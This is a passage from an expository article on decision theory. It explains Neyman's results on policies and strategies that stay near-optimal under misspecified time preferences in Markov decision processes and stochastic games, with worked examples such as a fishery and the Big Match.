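u_low(g) = u_1g_1 + u_2g_2 + ... + β × (lower limit of the running averages of g),

and u_high(g) uses the upper limit instead. Both bounds are measurable, so their expected values exist. They equal u(g) when u is impatient or the running averages converge.

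Theorem 6 states that, for every finite Markov decision process, valuation v and ε > 0, there are a policy π and a δ > 0 such that

E_π[u_low(g)] ≥ E_σ[w_high(g)] − ε

for all valuations u and w within δ of v and every policy σ. Here E_π is the expected value when the decision maker follows π. The theorem thus compares a pessimistic value of the chosen policy with an optimistic value of every alternative.

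This requirement is stronger than Theorem 5's. Let g be a stream whose running averages keep swinging between values close to −1 and close to 1, and consider a lottery that yields g or −g with equal probability. The expected payoff in every period is 0, so the stream of expected payoffs is worth 0 under every valuation. But whichever stream occurs, its running averages have lower limit −1 and upper limit 1, so under a patient valuation the lottery's pessimistic value is −1 and its optimistic value is 1.

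If this lottery were the only option, it would pass the test of Theorem 5 but fail that of Theorem 6. Neyman uses it to show that checking impatient valuations is not enough for random streams. Every impatient valuation gives the lottery an expected value of 0, so the gap between −1 and 1 appears only under valuations that put some weight on the distant future.

The robust policy avoids this problem because it eventually becomes stationary. In a finite process, the running averages of payoffs under a stationary policy converge with probability 1, so the policy's pessimistic and optimistic values are equal. Under other policies, the averages may oscillate without converging, but their expected upper limit cannot exceed the long-run value of the initial state.

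Theorem 6 implies Theorem 5. The value of a policy's expected stream under u is at least the expected value of u_low(g) and at most that of u_high(g), because the lower limit of the expected averages is at least the expected lower limit, and the upper limit of the expected averages is at most the expected upper limit.

### Near weights of any shape

The backward calculation works for any weights before the cutoff, whether they rise, fall or are negative. Theorem 7 uses this to allow preferences that violate the time value of money principle in the near future. The decision maker adds a weighted sum ω_1g_1 + ω_2g_2 + ... to a patient valuation of g, and the weights need only have absolute values with a finite sum. Some policy is then near-optimal, in the same pessimistic-against-optimistic sense as before, for all valuations close to the patient one and all weights that differ from ω by less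 than δ in total.

For example, suppose someone puts weight 0.1 on period 1, 0.4 on period 2 and 0.5 on the distant future. (Doubling these weights gives the form in the theorem without changing the ranking.) They would rather receive 1 in period 2 than in period 1, so their preference is not a valuation. In the work-or-cash process, cashing at once is worth 0.46 to them, always working 0.60, and working once before cashing 0.66. The theorem therefore covers a person who prefers a short sequence of weekends that gets better, as many of Loewenstein and Prelec's participants did, provided that weights can describe their preference and their view of the distant future obeys the principle.

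Theorem 7 measures errors in the two parts differently. The total error in the near weights ω must be small, but the patient part may be replaced by any valuation close to it in the sup distance. Such valuations include averages over any sufficiently long horizon, even though the weights in such an average differ from zero by a total of 1.

### Why the principle matters for the distant future

Without the time value of money principle, robustness can fail in a process with only three states. In the initial state, the decision maker chooses between left, which yields (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and right, which yields (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). After the first period, the process alternates between the other two states, one with payoff 1 and the other with payoff 0.

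Applying a patient valuation to the even periods alone, as in the earlier example, makes going right worth 1 and going left worth 0. Applying it to the odd periods alone swaps these values. Both preferences give each individual period zero weight, so the sup distance between them is zero. But a decision maker who goes left with probability p gets p under the odd preference and 1 − p under the even one, so they fall at least 0.5 short of the optimal value under one of the two.

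Neither preference is a valuation. The odd one violates the principle because it assigns value 0 to (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) but value 1 to the same stream delayed by one period. Under a valuation, going left is better than going right by w_1 − w_2 + w_3 − ..., which is at most w_1 because the weights never increase, so the choice hardly matters if w_1 is small.

Neyman states a stronger version of this result without giving an example. Robustness can fail even if a unit payoff in any period is at least as good as one in the next, and every increase in a payoff is a strict improvement. To see this in the same process, give half the weight to discounting at r = 0.5 and the other half to either the odd or the even preference. The two mixtures satisfy both conditions and have identical weights on every single period. The values of the two choices are now as follows:

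| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting and odd periods | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Discounting and even periods | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The decision maker does best by going left with probability 2/3, which gives a shortfall of 0.22 under both mixtures. Any other probability increases the shortfall under one mixture.

The proof of Theorem 5 fails for such preferences at the step where the lemma rewrites the tail as a combination of running averages. If weights can rise, some of these averages have negative shares, so the tail's value need not be close to V(s) even when all long averages are.

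### Finding the stationary policy

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof that compares the pure stationary policies. The discounted value of such a policy solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor 1 − r. Two policies' values from a given state are therefore equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. Since there are finitely many policies and states, there is a discount factor below 1 beyond which no two policies' values from the same state cross. A policy that is optimal from every state at some higher factor remains optimal as the factor rises toward 1.

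In the fishery, someone who starts with a depleted stock, rests until it recovers and then fishes lightly gets 2(1 − r)/(1 + 3r). Fishing the depleted stock forever gives 1. The two values are equal only at r = 0.2, and resting is better at every lower rate.

One known algorithm extends linear programming from ordinary numbers to power series in which the discount rate is a variable. It divides the range of discount factors into intervals so that one policy stays optimal within each. It stops after finitely many steps, but there is no known guarantee on how many. Another algorithm solves a nested sequence of optimality equations. For a process with S states, it requires 3(S + 1) linear programs and takes polynomial time, meaning that a polynomial in the problem's size bounds the number of steps. When Grand-Clément and Petrik wrote, they knew of no public implementation of either algorithm.

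An easier method is to solve the ordinary discounted problem at a discount factor close to 1. To show how close it has to be, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number such that, at every higher discount factor below 1, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It is 0.8 in the fishery.

This number can be larger than the point from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal. In one of their examples, the decision maker chooses once among three actions. With discount factor γ, the resulting total discounted payoffs are

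- 1 for the first action;
- 6γ − 8γ² for the second;
- (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² for the third.

The first action is Blackwell-optimal and is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem at 3/4 may return it, even though it is worse at every other discount factor above 1/2. The Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

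It is also unsafe to try a few discount factors and stop when the optimal policy no longer changes. For any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a process with only two policies in which the optimal one changes at exactly those factors.

They do prove an explicit bound for processes whose probabilities and payoffs are all fractions with a common denominator m. Let S be the number of states and q the largest numerator of a payoff, ignoring signs. With N = 2S − 1 and L = 2·S·q·m^(2S)·4^S, the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

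η = 1 / (2·N^(N/2+2)·(L + 1)^N).

In the proof, the discount factors at which two policies are equally good are roots of a polynomial. Multiplying this polynomial by m^(2S) makes its coefficients whole numbers, and 1 is always a root too. Siegfried Rump's 1979 theorem gives a minimum distance between different roots of such a polynomial, so the largest discount factor below 1 at which the two policies are equally good cannot be arbitrarily close to 1.

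The bound can be very far from the true value. For the fishery, S = 2, m = 4 and q = 16, so L = 262,144 and η is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The formula therefore requires a discount rate this small, although any rate below 0.2 would work. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish the corresponding discount factor from 1.

The number of digits in η grows only polynomially with the size of the process, so interior-point methods for linear programming can solve the discounted problem exactly in polynomial time. Policy iteration, which improves a policy step by step, may be slow at such a low discount rate. Grand-Clément and Petrik suggest that using the special form of the polynomials could tighten the bound.

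Neyman's construction works with any stationary policy whose long averages approach V(s) from every state, even if the policy isn't Blackwell optimal. In a finite process, any stationary policy with the best long-run average meets this condition. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that linear programming can find such a policy efficiently, without a discount rate close to zero. In their three-action example, every action leads to a long-run average of 0, so any of them would work after the cutoff. The backward calculation chooses among them before the cutoff, when the difference may still matter.

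## Infinite processes and games: when robustness holds

The proof for finite processes uses only two facts about the long-run value. One policy's average payoff is close to this value over every long horizon, and no policy's average exceeds it by more than a little. Neyman (2026) shows that these facts are both necessary and sufficient for robustness. A version of them also determines whether robustness holds for processes with infinitely many states and for games.

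The paper considers only impatient valuations and requires the same margin of error for all of them. A player has robust strategies if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that, for any set of valuations less than δ apart, some strategy's value under each valuation is at most ε below the best attainable value under any other valuation in the set. Weak robustness does not require values to be stable across valuations, so the strategy only has to be within ε of the best attainable value under each valuation in the set.

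### Infinitely many states

The stream of ever longer blocks of 1s and 0s can be treated as a process whose state is the date and in which the decision maker has no choices. This process is weakly robust because its only policy is always optimal. But it is not robust, because that policy's value is unstable, as in Example 2 of the 2023 article.

Other infinite processes lack even weak robustness. Suppose the decision maker names a whole number k in period 1, then receives 1 for k periods and 0 afterwards. The state records how many payments are left. Under any impatient valuation, they can get as close as they like to 1 − w_1 by naming a large enough number, so the best attainable value hardly differs between nearby valuations. But naming a million yields only 0.001 under the average over a billion periods. Every other number, and every lottery over numbers, is also far from optimal when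 the average covers enough periods.

For a single decision maker, Theorem 3 of the 2026 paper implies that robust policies exist exactly when every state s has a long-run value V(s) such that, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon N for which

- some policy's expected average payoff is at least V(s) − ε over every horizon of N periods or more, from every state s;
- no policy's expected average payoff exceeds V(s) + ε over any such horizon.

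The process of blocks has no such V, because its averages never converge. The process with the named number has none either, because the first condition would require the initial state's long-run value to be at most 0 and the second would require it to be at least 1.

The same N must also work for every state. If a state has k payments of 1 left and pays 0 afterwards, its average payoff converges to 0, but its average over the first k periods is 1, so no single N works for all k. This problem cannot arise in a finite process, because the largest N required for any state works for all of them.

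Robustness can hold even with infinitely many states. Suppose the fishing community receives only noisy signals of whether its stock is healthy. The relevant state is then the community's belief that the stock is healthy, which can be any probability between 0 and 1. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every such problem with finitely many underlying states, actions and signals has a single policy that is near-optimal over all long horizons (reported in Renault, *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, 2019). A small change in the initial belief changes the value of every policy only slightly, so the same N works for all beliefs, and Theorem 3 applies.

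### What a player can guarantee

In a stochastic game, several players choose actions at the same time, and these actions together determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A player's maxmin value is the most that the player can guarantee, whatever the others do. We can calculate it by treating the other players as a single opponent who wants to minimise the player's payoff.

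Neyman says that V is a player's uniform maxmin value if, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that

- the player has one strategy that guarantees an average of at least V(s) − ε over every horizon of N periods or more, from every state s;
- under every impatient valuation whose first weight is below 1/N, the others have a reply to any strategy of the player that keeps the player's payoff to at most V(s) + ε.

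The first condition is stated only for averages because it then extends to all sufficiently patient valuations. It extends because the player uses the same strategy at every horizon and an impatient valuation is an average of n-period averages. This argument doesn't work for the second condition, because the opponents may need different replies at different horizons. A single decision maker has no opponents, so both conditions can be stated in terms of averages.

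By Theorem 3, a player has robust strategies exactly when the uniform maxmin value exists, and the player can then choose a robust strategy that varies uniformly continuously with the valuation.

To prove that the value is sufficient, Neyman constructs a strategy that follows a plan for the early periods and then switches to the long-run strategy. The plan is chosen as in a finite decision process with V as the final payoff. The long-run strategy starts afresh at the cutoff and may depend on everything that happens after it. The opponents can combine their replies in the same way, which limits what any other strategy could achieve. This gives a robust strategy near every impatient valuation and every limit of such valuations. Compactness then yields a single margin of error and a finite list of strategies.

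The player can blend the listed strategies by drawing one at random before play and following it throughout. The opponents' best reply to the blend cannot hurt the player more than separate best replies to each strategy in it, so the guarantee still holds. Changing the probabilities used in the draw by 0.01 in total variation changes the probability of any event in the game by at most 0.01, whatever the opponents do.

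The proof of the converse is shorter. The averages over N periods or more are all within 1/N of one another, and so are all impatient valuations with first weights below 1/N. If N is large enough, one robust strategy is therefore near-optimal for all of them, and their maxmin values differ by at most ε. As ε shrinks, these values converge to a limit V. The robust strategies nearly guarantee V, and no strategy can beat it by much.

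### Continuity and uniform continuity

The maxmin value is continuous because, by the argument for Proposition 4, any valuation close enough to a given impatient one assigns almost the same payoff to every combination of strategies.

This argument applies even to the process of blocks, so continuity cannot guarantee robustness. Under continuity, how close is close enough depends on the valuation. Uniform continuity requires a single distance that works for every valuation. A decision maker needs this if they know the size of their error but not the true valuation.

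The maxmin value is uniformly continuous in every finite stochastic game (Theorem 1 of the 2026 paper). Uniform continuity of the value is not enough for robustness in general. In the process with the named number, the best value from the initial state is uniformly continuous, but no policy is safe.

### Earlier results for two opposed players

In 1976, Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved that the n-period values and the discounted values converge to the same limit in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The convergence can be slower than for a single decision maker. In one of Renault's examples, Player 1 wants to cross a yard while Player 2 holds one snowball. In every period, Player 1 hides or runs and Player 2 waits or throws. Player 1 gets 0 forever if they run when Player 2 throws, and 1 forever if they run when Player 2 waits or hide when Player 2 throws. If Player 1 hides and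 Player 2 waits, the payoff is 0 for that period and the game repeats.

The game's value is 1/(1 + √r) at discount rate r, which is 0.91 at 1 percent and 0.99 at 0.01 percent. The value comes within ε of its limit of 1 only when the rate is roughly ε² or less. In a finite decision process, the gap between the value and its limit shrinks at least in proportion to the rate once the rate is small enough. The safe margin of error in a game can therefore be much smaller than the loss the player is willing to accept.

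Jean-François Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that both players also have strategies that are near-optimal over all long horizons and at all low discount rates. The strategy in their proof acts in each period as if the discount rate were some small number. High payoffs tend to lower that number, which makes the player more patient, and low payoffs tend to raise it.

Neyman credits Bruno Ziliotto's *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) and *Tauberian theorems for general iterations of operators* (2016) with extending Bewley and Kohlberg's convergence result to all impatient valuations whose first weight shrinks to zero. But in the 2014 paper, Ziliotto attributes this extension to earlier work. He notes that Mertens and Neyman's theorem already provides one near-optimal strategy for all these valuations, because each is an average of n-period averages. His own theorem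 concerns weights that may rise and fall. The 2026 result is therefore new in covering players who put substantial weight on both the near and the distant future, giving one margin of error for everyone, and letting strategies change gradually with the valuation, but not in its treatment of very patient players.

The assumption that weights are non-increasing matters more in games than in decision processes. According to Ziliotto, Renault and Xavier Venel proved that a single decision maker in a finite process has one policy that is near-optimal for all weightings whose period-to-period changes have a small enough sum, even if some weights rise. Ziliotto uses a two-player game to show that this result does not extend naturally to robust strategies in games.

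### The Big Match

A robust policy in a finite decision process can depend on only the date and the current state. In the Big Match, a game Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, that information is not enough. In every period, Player 2 secretly chooses 0 or 1 and Player 1 guesses the choice. Once Player 1 guesses 1, the payoff from that period repeats forever.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
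|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses 0 | 1, and play continues | 0, and play continues |
| Player 1 guesses 1 | 0 in this and every later period | 1 in this and every later period |

Player 2 can hold the expected payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every period. If Player 1 knows the weights, they can guarantee 1/2 by guessing 1 in period t with probability

w_t / (2w_t + w_{t+1} + w_{t+2} + ...).

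The value is therefore 1/2 under every impatient valuation, so an error in the weights does not change it, but the error can make the strategy perform much worse. At a discount rate of 1 percent, Player 1 follows the formula by guessing 1 with probability about 0.0099 in every period. If the rate is really 0.01 percent and Player 2 always chooses 0, Player 1 will probably guess 1 within a few hundred periods and receive 0 from then on. The expected payoff is about 0.01 instead of 0.5, although the weights in the two valuations differ by less than 0.01 in every period.

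No other Markov strategy solves the problem. Suppose the probability of guessing 1 depends only on the date. The probability that the first guess of 1 comes after period T shrinks to zero as T grows, so Player 2 can pick a T that makes it less than 0.01, then choose 0 through period T and 1 afterward. If Player 1 guesses 1 by period T, the payoff is 0 forever, and after period T every guess of 0 earns nothing. Player 1 therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of earning anything after period T.

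In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that avoids this by keeping score. Renault presents a version that we can describe with a credit k. The credit starts at M, rises by 1 after each correct guess of 0, and falls by 1 after each wrong guess of 0. Player 1 guesses 1 with probability 1/(k + 1)², and so rarely takes that risk when k is large but always takes it when k reaches 0.

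To see why this works, assign the worth k/(2(k + 1)) to a credit of k, and the worth 1 or 0 to a payoff that repeats forever. With M = 9, the initial worth is 0.45 and Player 1 guesses 1 with probability 0.01. The expected worth after the first period is

- 0.99 × 10/22 = 0.45 if Player 2 chooses 0;
- 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 8/18 = 0.45 if Player 2 chooses 1.

The same calculation works for every positive credit, and at a credit of 0 the worth cannot fall. So Player 2 cannot lower the expected worth below 0.45. While play continues, wrong guesses outnumber correct ones by at most 9, so Player 1's average after t periods is at least 1/2 − 4.5/t. Renault shows that the strategy guarantees an expected average of at least 0.45 − 4.5/n over every horizon n. Starting with M = 49 raises the 0.45 to 0.49.

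Player 2's earlier reply now fails. While Player 2 chooses 0, the credit keeps rising, and the probability that Player 1 ever guesses 1 is below 0.1. Once Player 2 switches to 1, the credit falls until Player 1 guesses 1 and wins forever.

Memory matters because Player 2 can change their behaviour over time. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) notes that if Player 2 had to choose 0 with the same probability in every period, Player 1 could secure 1/2 at every discount rate by guessing 0 or 1 with equal probability in the first period and always guessing 0 afterwards. A single decision maker is in a similar position to Player 1 facing such an opponent, since the transition rule never changes.

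Neyman relates this to the principle that sunk costs should not affect decisions. In the Big Match, past correct guesses have no effect on future payoffs, so a player who knows the weights can ignore those guesses. He proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in Markov strategies whenever the weights are known. When the weights are uncertain, the player can use past payoffs to see which of the possible valuations are doing well so far, and adjust to protect the others.

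Near-optimal strategies can use little memory. In *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) prove that every finite zero-sum game has near-optimal strategies whose number of memory states over the first n periods grows only in proportion to log n, even if the opponent can see the memory. Earlier strategies needed a number proportional to n. In the Big Match, no fixed number is enough if the memory is visible, because Player 2 can then hold the long-run payoff as close to 0 as they like. But Hansen and colleagues had earlier shown that a fixed number is enough if Player 1 can hide the memory and use the date.

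Markov strategies, which do not require memory, are enough for robustness in finite zero-sum games where at most one player has a choice in each state. They are also enough in irreducible games, where play keeps returning to the same set of states whatever stationary strategies the players use.

### Several players with different interests

When players' interests are not directly opposed, aiming to guarantee a payoff may be too cautious. Neyman gives the example of countries deciding how much to cut emissions. Each country's best choice depends on what the others do, which depends on how they discount the future. A country may therefore be wrong about the others' valuations as well as its own.

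A combination of strategies, one for each player, is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. In a robust ε-equilibrium for a set of possible valuations, a player who deviates gets at most ε more under any valuation in the set than they would get without deviating, whether that payoff is measured under the same valuation or any other in the set. Deviating therefore never gains a player more than ε under any of these valuations, and each player's equilibrium payoff varies by at most ε across them.

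By Theorem 5, a game has robust equilibria exactly when it has uniform approximate equilibrium payoffs. A game has such payoffs if, for every ε > 0, there are a number N and a combination of strategies such that, for any two horizons of at least N periods, no player who deviates can get over ε more over one horizon than the combination gives them over the other. In that case, finitely many combinations are enough to cover all possible valuations of all the players.

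The theorem does not provide a combination that varies continuously with the valuations, because a blend of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Suppose two friends each choose café A or café B, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium. If each independently chooses A with probability 0.3, they meet with probability 0.58, but either could raise this to 0.7 by always going to B.

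In practice, players whose estimates of the valuations differ slightly may choose different combinations of strategies from the same finite list, a case the theorem does not address. Each combination is robust when everyone follows it, but the strategies the players actually use may not form an equilibrium together.

The friends could avoid this by looking at the same public signal and both going to A if it shows heads. Theorem 4 covers three kinds of equilibrium with signals:

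- In a sunspot equilibrium, all players see one public signal before play.
- In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a private signal before play.
- In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the players receive private signals in every period.

For each kind, robust equilibria exist exactly when the corresponding uniform approximate payoffs do. The equilibrium can then vary uniformly continuously with the valuations, because a preliminary random draw can select one equilibrium for everyone. The players need a device they trust, and in the third case it must operate throughout the game.

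Neyman combines these theorems with earlier existence results to establish what holds in finite games:

| Finite game | Robust solution | Continuous choice |
|---|---|---|
| One decision maker | Always exists, with a Markov policy | Yes |
| What one player can guarantee against all others | Always exists, but may require memory | Yes |
| Nash equilibrium, two players | Always exists | Not proved |
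| Nash equilibrium, three or more players | Exists in irreducible games, games with at most one player choosing in each state, and three-player games with one non-absorbing state | Not proved |
| Nash equilibrium, other games with three or more players | Unknown in general | Unknown in general |
| Private signals in every period, any number of players | Always exists | Yes |

A state is absorbing if play never leaves it, as when Player 1 has guessed 1 in the Big Match. The unknown cases remain because it is a long-standing open problem whether every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. By Theorem 5, this is equivalent for finite games to whether robust equilibria always exist.

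### Other kinds of game

The open problem does not arise in continuous time. Neyman states that every continuous-time game with finitely many states and actions has robust equilibria, and that the players can choose an ε-equilibrium that varies uniformly continuously with their valuations. They can replace the public signal with a lottery that no single player controls. For example, two players can each pick heads or tails at random and let the outcome depend on whether they match. If one of them picks heads or tails with equal probability, the other cannot influence the probability of a match. Players can run such lotteries in continuous time without lowering their payoffs, but in discrete time they have to use actions that may affect payoffs and the next state.

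Missing information can prevent robustness, depending on who lacks it. If only one player in a repeated two-player zero-sum game knows which game it is, Neyman states without proof that robust optimal strategies exist. If both players have private information about the game, a uniform value may not exist, in which case robust optimal strategies do not exist either. The same can happen if two opposed players see each other's actions but not the state, even with finitely many states and actions. A single decision maker who cannot see the state does not have this problem.

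Robustness can also fail when players have infinitely many actions. In *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (2013), Guillaume Vigeral constructed a game with compact action sets, such as the set of all numbers from 0 to 1. Its value does not converge as the players become more patient, so no strategy can be robust. Mertens, Neyman and Dinah Rosenberg proved in 2009 that every zero-sum game with compact action sets and only one non-absorbing state has a uniform value, so this failure cannot occur in those games.

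## Other kinds of error and other ways to guard against them

Neyman proves that a finite Markov decision process has a policy that stays near-optimal when the weights on periods are slightly misspecified. He takes the payoffs and transition probabilities as known and assumes that the decision maker satisfies his axioms exactly. In practice, any of these assumptions may be slightly wrong.

### Errors in payoffs

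Small errors in payoffs do little harm, however patient the decision maker is. Suppose every payoff in the model differs from the true one by at most η. A policy produces the same play under both sets of payoffs, so its true stream f and its modelled stream f′ differ by at most η in every period. Their values therefore differ by at most η under any valuation v.

Now suppose the policy is ε-optimal for the modelled payoffs, and let h and h′ be the true and modelled streams of any other policy. Then

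v(f) ≥ v(f′) − η ≥ v(h′) − ε − η ≥ v(h) − ε − 2η,

so the policy is (ε + 2η)-optimal for the true payoffs. The same steps turn a robust ε-optimiser into a robust (ε + 2η)-optimiser, with the same margin for errors in the weights.

The bound cannot be improved. If two actions really pay 1.99 and 2.01 in every period but the model gives both a payoff of 2, then η is 0.01, and a decision maker who picks the first action loses 0.02 per period.

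### Errors in transition probabilities

Errors in transition probabilities can accumulate. The machine in the earlier example pays 1 per period until it breaks down and 0 afterwards. Suppose the model leaves out breakdowns, which really happen with probability η after each period. The machine's discounted value x satisfies x = r + (1 − r)(1 − η)x, so

x = r / (r + η − rη).

With η = 0.001, the machine is worth 0.99 at a discount rate of 10 percent, 0.50 at 0.1 percent and 0.09 at 0.01 percent. In the model, its value is 1 at all three rates. Someone who relied on the model and chose the machine over a perpetuity of 0.6 would lose 0.1 at a rate of 0.1 percent and 0.51 at 0.01 percent.

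Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and, for every state and action, we can match the true and modelled transitions so that they lead to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. The true and modelled plays then still agree in period t with probability at least (1 − η)^(t−1). Weighting these probabilities by r(1 − r)^(t−1), where r is the discount rate, and adding them up gives r/(r + η − rη). A policy's true and modelled values therefore differ by at most 1 − r/(r + η − rη), and an error of this size can produce that difference. If η is one hundredth of the discount rate, the difference is at most about 0.01.

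Whether a transition error is small therefore depends on the decision maker's patience. For a patient valuation, any positive breakdown probability lowers the machine's value from 1 to 0.

### An open problem about transitions

This jump occurs because the model assigns zero probability to a possible transition. Misjudging the probability of a transition that the model includes is less serious. In the fishery, a depleted stock has a long-run value of 2 whether it recovers with probability 0.25 or 0.01 per period of rest. The value falls to 1 only if recovery is impossible.

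Neyman ends his 2026 paper with an open problem about errors of the less serious kind. It concerns a finite two-player zero-sum game with transition rule q, and a sequence of rules q_1, q_2, ... that converges to q and never allows a transition impossible under q. Eilon Solan proved in 2003 that the long-run values of the games with rules q_k converge to that of the original game. But the near-optimal strategies, and the horizon from which they work, may depend on k. Neyman asks "whether this dependence can be removed".

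His formal question is whether there are functions v_w on the states, one for each impatient valuation w, with the following property. For every ε > 0 there are strategies σ_ε and τ_ε and numbers n_ε and k_ε such that

ε + E_k[u_n(g); σ_ε, τ] ≥ v_w(z) ≥ E_k[u_n(g); σ, τ_ε] − ε

for every initial state z, all n > n_ε and k > k_ε, and all strategies σ and τ. Here E_k[u_n(g); σ, τ] is Player 1's expected n-period average when the players use σ and τ and the transition rule is q_k.

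The label w has no role in this inequality. The inequality involves only long averages, so every v_w must equal the long-run value. The label matters for Neyman's claim that, if the answer is positive, each player has one strategy that is near-optimal for all late q_k and all impatient valuations close to w.

The answer is yes for a single decision maker, a case Neyman does not discuss. Let π be a Blackwell-optimal policy under q. Solan's theorem implies that the best long-run value under q_k converges to the best long-run value under q. Applied to the process in which π is the only policy, the theorem implies that the long-run value of π converges too. Discounted values at a fixed rate r also converge, so we can choose one small r at which the discounted values are close to the long-run values for all large k. The earlier calculation for long averages then gives a horizon that depends on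 r but not on k, so π is near-optimal under q_k for all large k.

It follows that a patient decision maker should include every transition that might be possible, even if they can only guess its probability.

### Decision makers who nearly satisfy the axioms

Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon*, ask whether someone who almost satisfies an axiom is close to someone who satisfies it exactly. They start with a well-known violation of expected utility theory. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 82 percent of respondents preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but 83 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both.

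The violation is small by one measure. A version of prospect theory fitted to experimental data predicts that people would switch to the 3,000 in the second pair if its probability were 27 percent instead of 25.

Chambers and Echenique consider a person whose choices may violate one of the axioms of expected utility, but only slightly, so that changing the probabilities by less than ε is always enough to restore it. They prove that some expected utility function is then close to a function that represents the person's actual preference. If both functions are scaled to run from 0 to 1, they differ by less than (m − 1)ε for a lottery with m prizes. A similar result holds for payments that depend on which of finitely many states occurs. If a function of these payments violates a version of additivity by at most ε, some linear function is within 2ε of it.

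Their results about time concern a single payment at a single date. Stationarity requires that someone who is indifferent between X at date t and Y at date t + s also be indifferent between X now and Y after a delay of s. If the second indifference always holds once we multiply Y by some factor between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, then the person's discount factor for each date t is within a factor of e^ε of γ^t, for some fixed γ. For example, quasi-hyperbolic discount factors of 1, 0.95 × 0.9, 0.95 × 0.9² and so on require multiplying Y by 1/0.95, or about 1.053. They are never more than 5 percent below the exponential factors 1, 0.9, 0.9² and so on.

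None of these theorems covers infinite streams, but the repeated doubling method that Chambers and Echenique use for uncertain payments extends to them. Suppose a decision maker strictly prefers higher perpetuities and satisfies all of Neyman's conditions except additivity. Let v(g) be the perpetuity as good as g, and suppose v(g + h) always differs from v(g) + v(h) by at most ε.

1. Setting h = g shows that v(2g)/2 is within ε/2 of v(g). Likewise, v(4g)/4 is within ε/4 of v(2g)/2, and so on. The numbers v(2^n·g)/2^n therefore converge to a limit u(g) that is within ε of v(g).
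2. After n doublings, the error in additivity is at most ε/2^n, so u is exactly additive.
3. Doubling two streams does not change which has the higher running total, so u obeys the time value of money principle. It also gives the perpetuity of 1 the value 1.

So u is a valuation within ε of v, and the best plan under u is within 2ε of the best under v.

The assumption is demanding because the same ε has to work for streams of every size. The cautious decision maker who values a stream at the lower of its one-period and two-period averages does not meet it. For the streams (0, 2, 0, ...) and (2, 0, 0, ...), the error in additivity is 1, and multiplying both streams by 100 raises it to 100. In general, if multiplying a stream by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number, the errors in additivity are either all zero or unbounded. Chambers and Echenique prove a similar result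 for payments that depend on the state. Closeness to a valuation therefore follows only for people whose errors do not grow in proportion to the stakes.

### Worst-case optimisation

A common response to uncertainty is to choose the plan whose lowest value across the possibilities is as high as possible. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent take this approach in their robust control theory, as do Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in their theory of decisions under imprecise beliefs. Neyman distinguishes it from his aim of near-optimality with a stable value, but the two aims almost coincide when the valuations are close enough.

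Let U be a set of valuations, and let f be a robust ε-optimiser for it, so that u(f) ≥ w(F) − ε for all u and w in U. The lowest value of f over U is then at least w(F) − ε for every w. No stream's lowest value can exceed w(F), so the lowest value of f is within ε of the highest possible. Conversely, if a stream h maximises the lowest value, then its lowest value is at least that of f, so h is also a robust ε-optimiser. A decision maker who knows that a robust plan exists can therefore find one by maximising the lowest value.

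The aims can conflict when the valuations are far apart. Suppose the first weight may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the choice is between a perpetuity of 0.2 and a stream that pays nothing in period 1 and 1 in every later period.

| | Value if w_1 = 0.1 | Value if w_1 = 0.9 | Lowest value | Largest shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetuity of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 now, then 1 forever | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

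Worst-case optimisation selects the perpetuity, even though it may fall 0.7 short of the best. The other stream never falls more than 0.1 short, but its value varies between 0.1 and 0.9, so it is not a robust 0.1-optimiser. A firm that would go bankrupt below 0.15 should take the perpetuity, but someone who can survive either outcome has good reason to prefer the other stream.

### Robust Markov decision processes

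Robust Markov decision processes apply worst-case optimisation to transition probabilities. The decision maker specifies an uncertainty set of possible transition rules and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, note that this problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. Researchers therefore restrict how errors in different parts of the process may be related.

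In an sa-rectangular set, the errors for different state-action pairs are unrelated, while in an s-rectangular set, the errors for different actions in the same state may be linked. Goyal and Grand-Clement study a third kind, r-rectangular sets, in which every transition is a known blend of a few uncertain probability distributions.

Ignoring links between errors can make a policy too cautious. Suppose warm water makes a healthy fish stock less likely to collapse but slows the recovery of a depleted one. An sa-rectangular set allows the water to be cold whenever the stock is healthy and warm whenever it is depleted. A community that plans for this combination is guarding against something that cannot happen if the temperature is constant.

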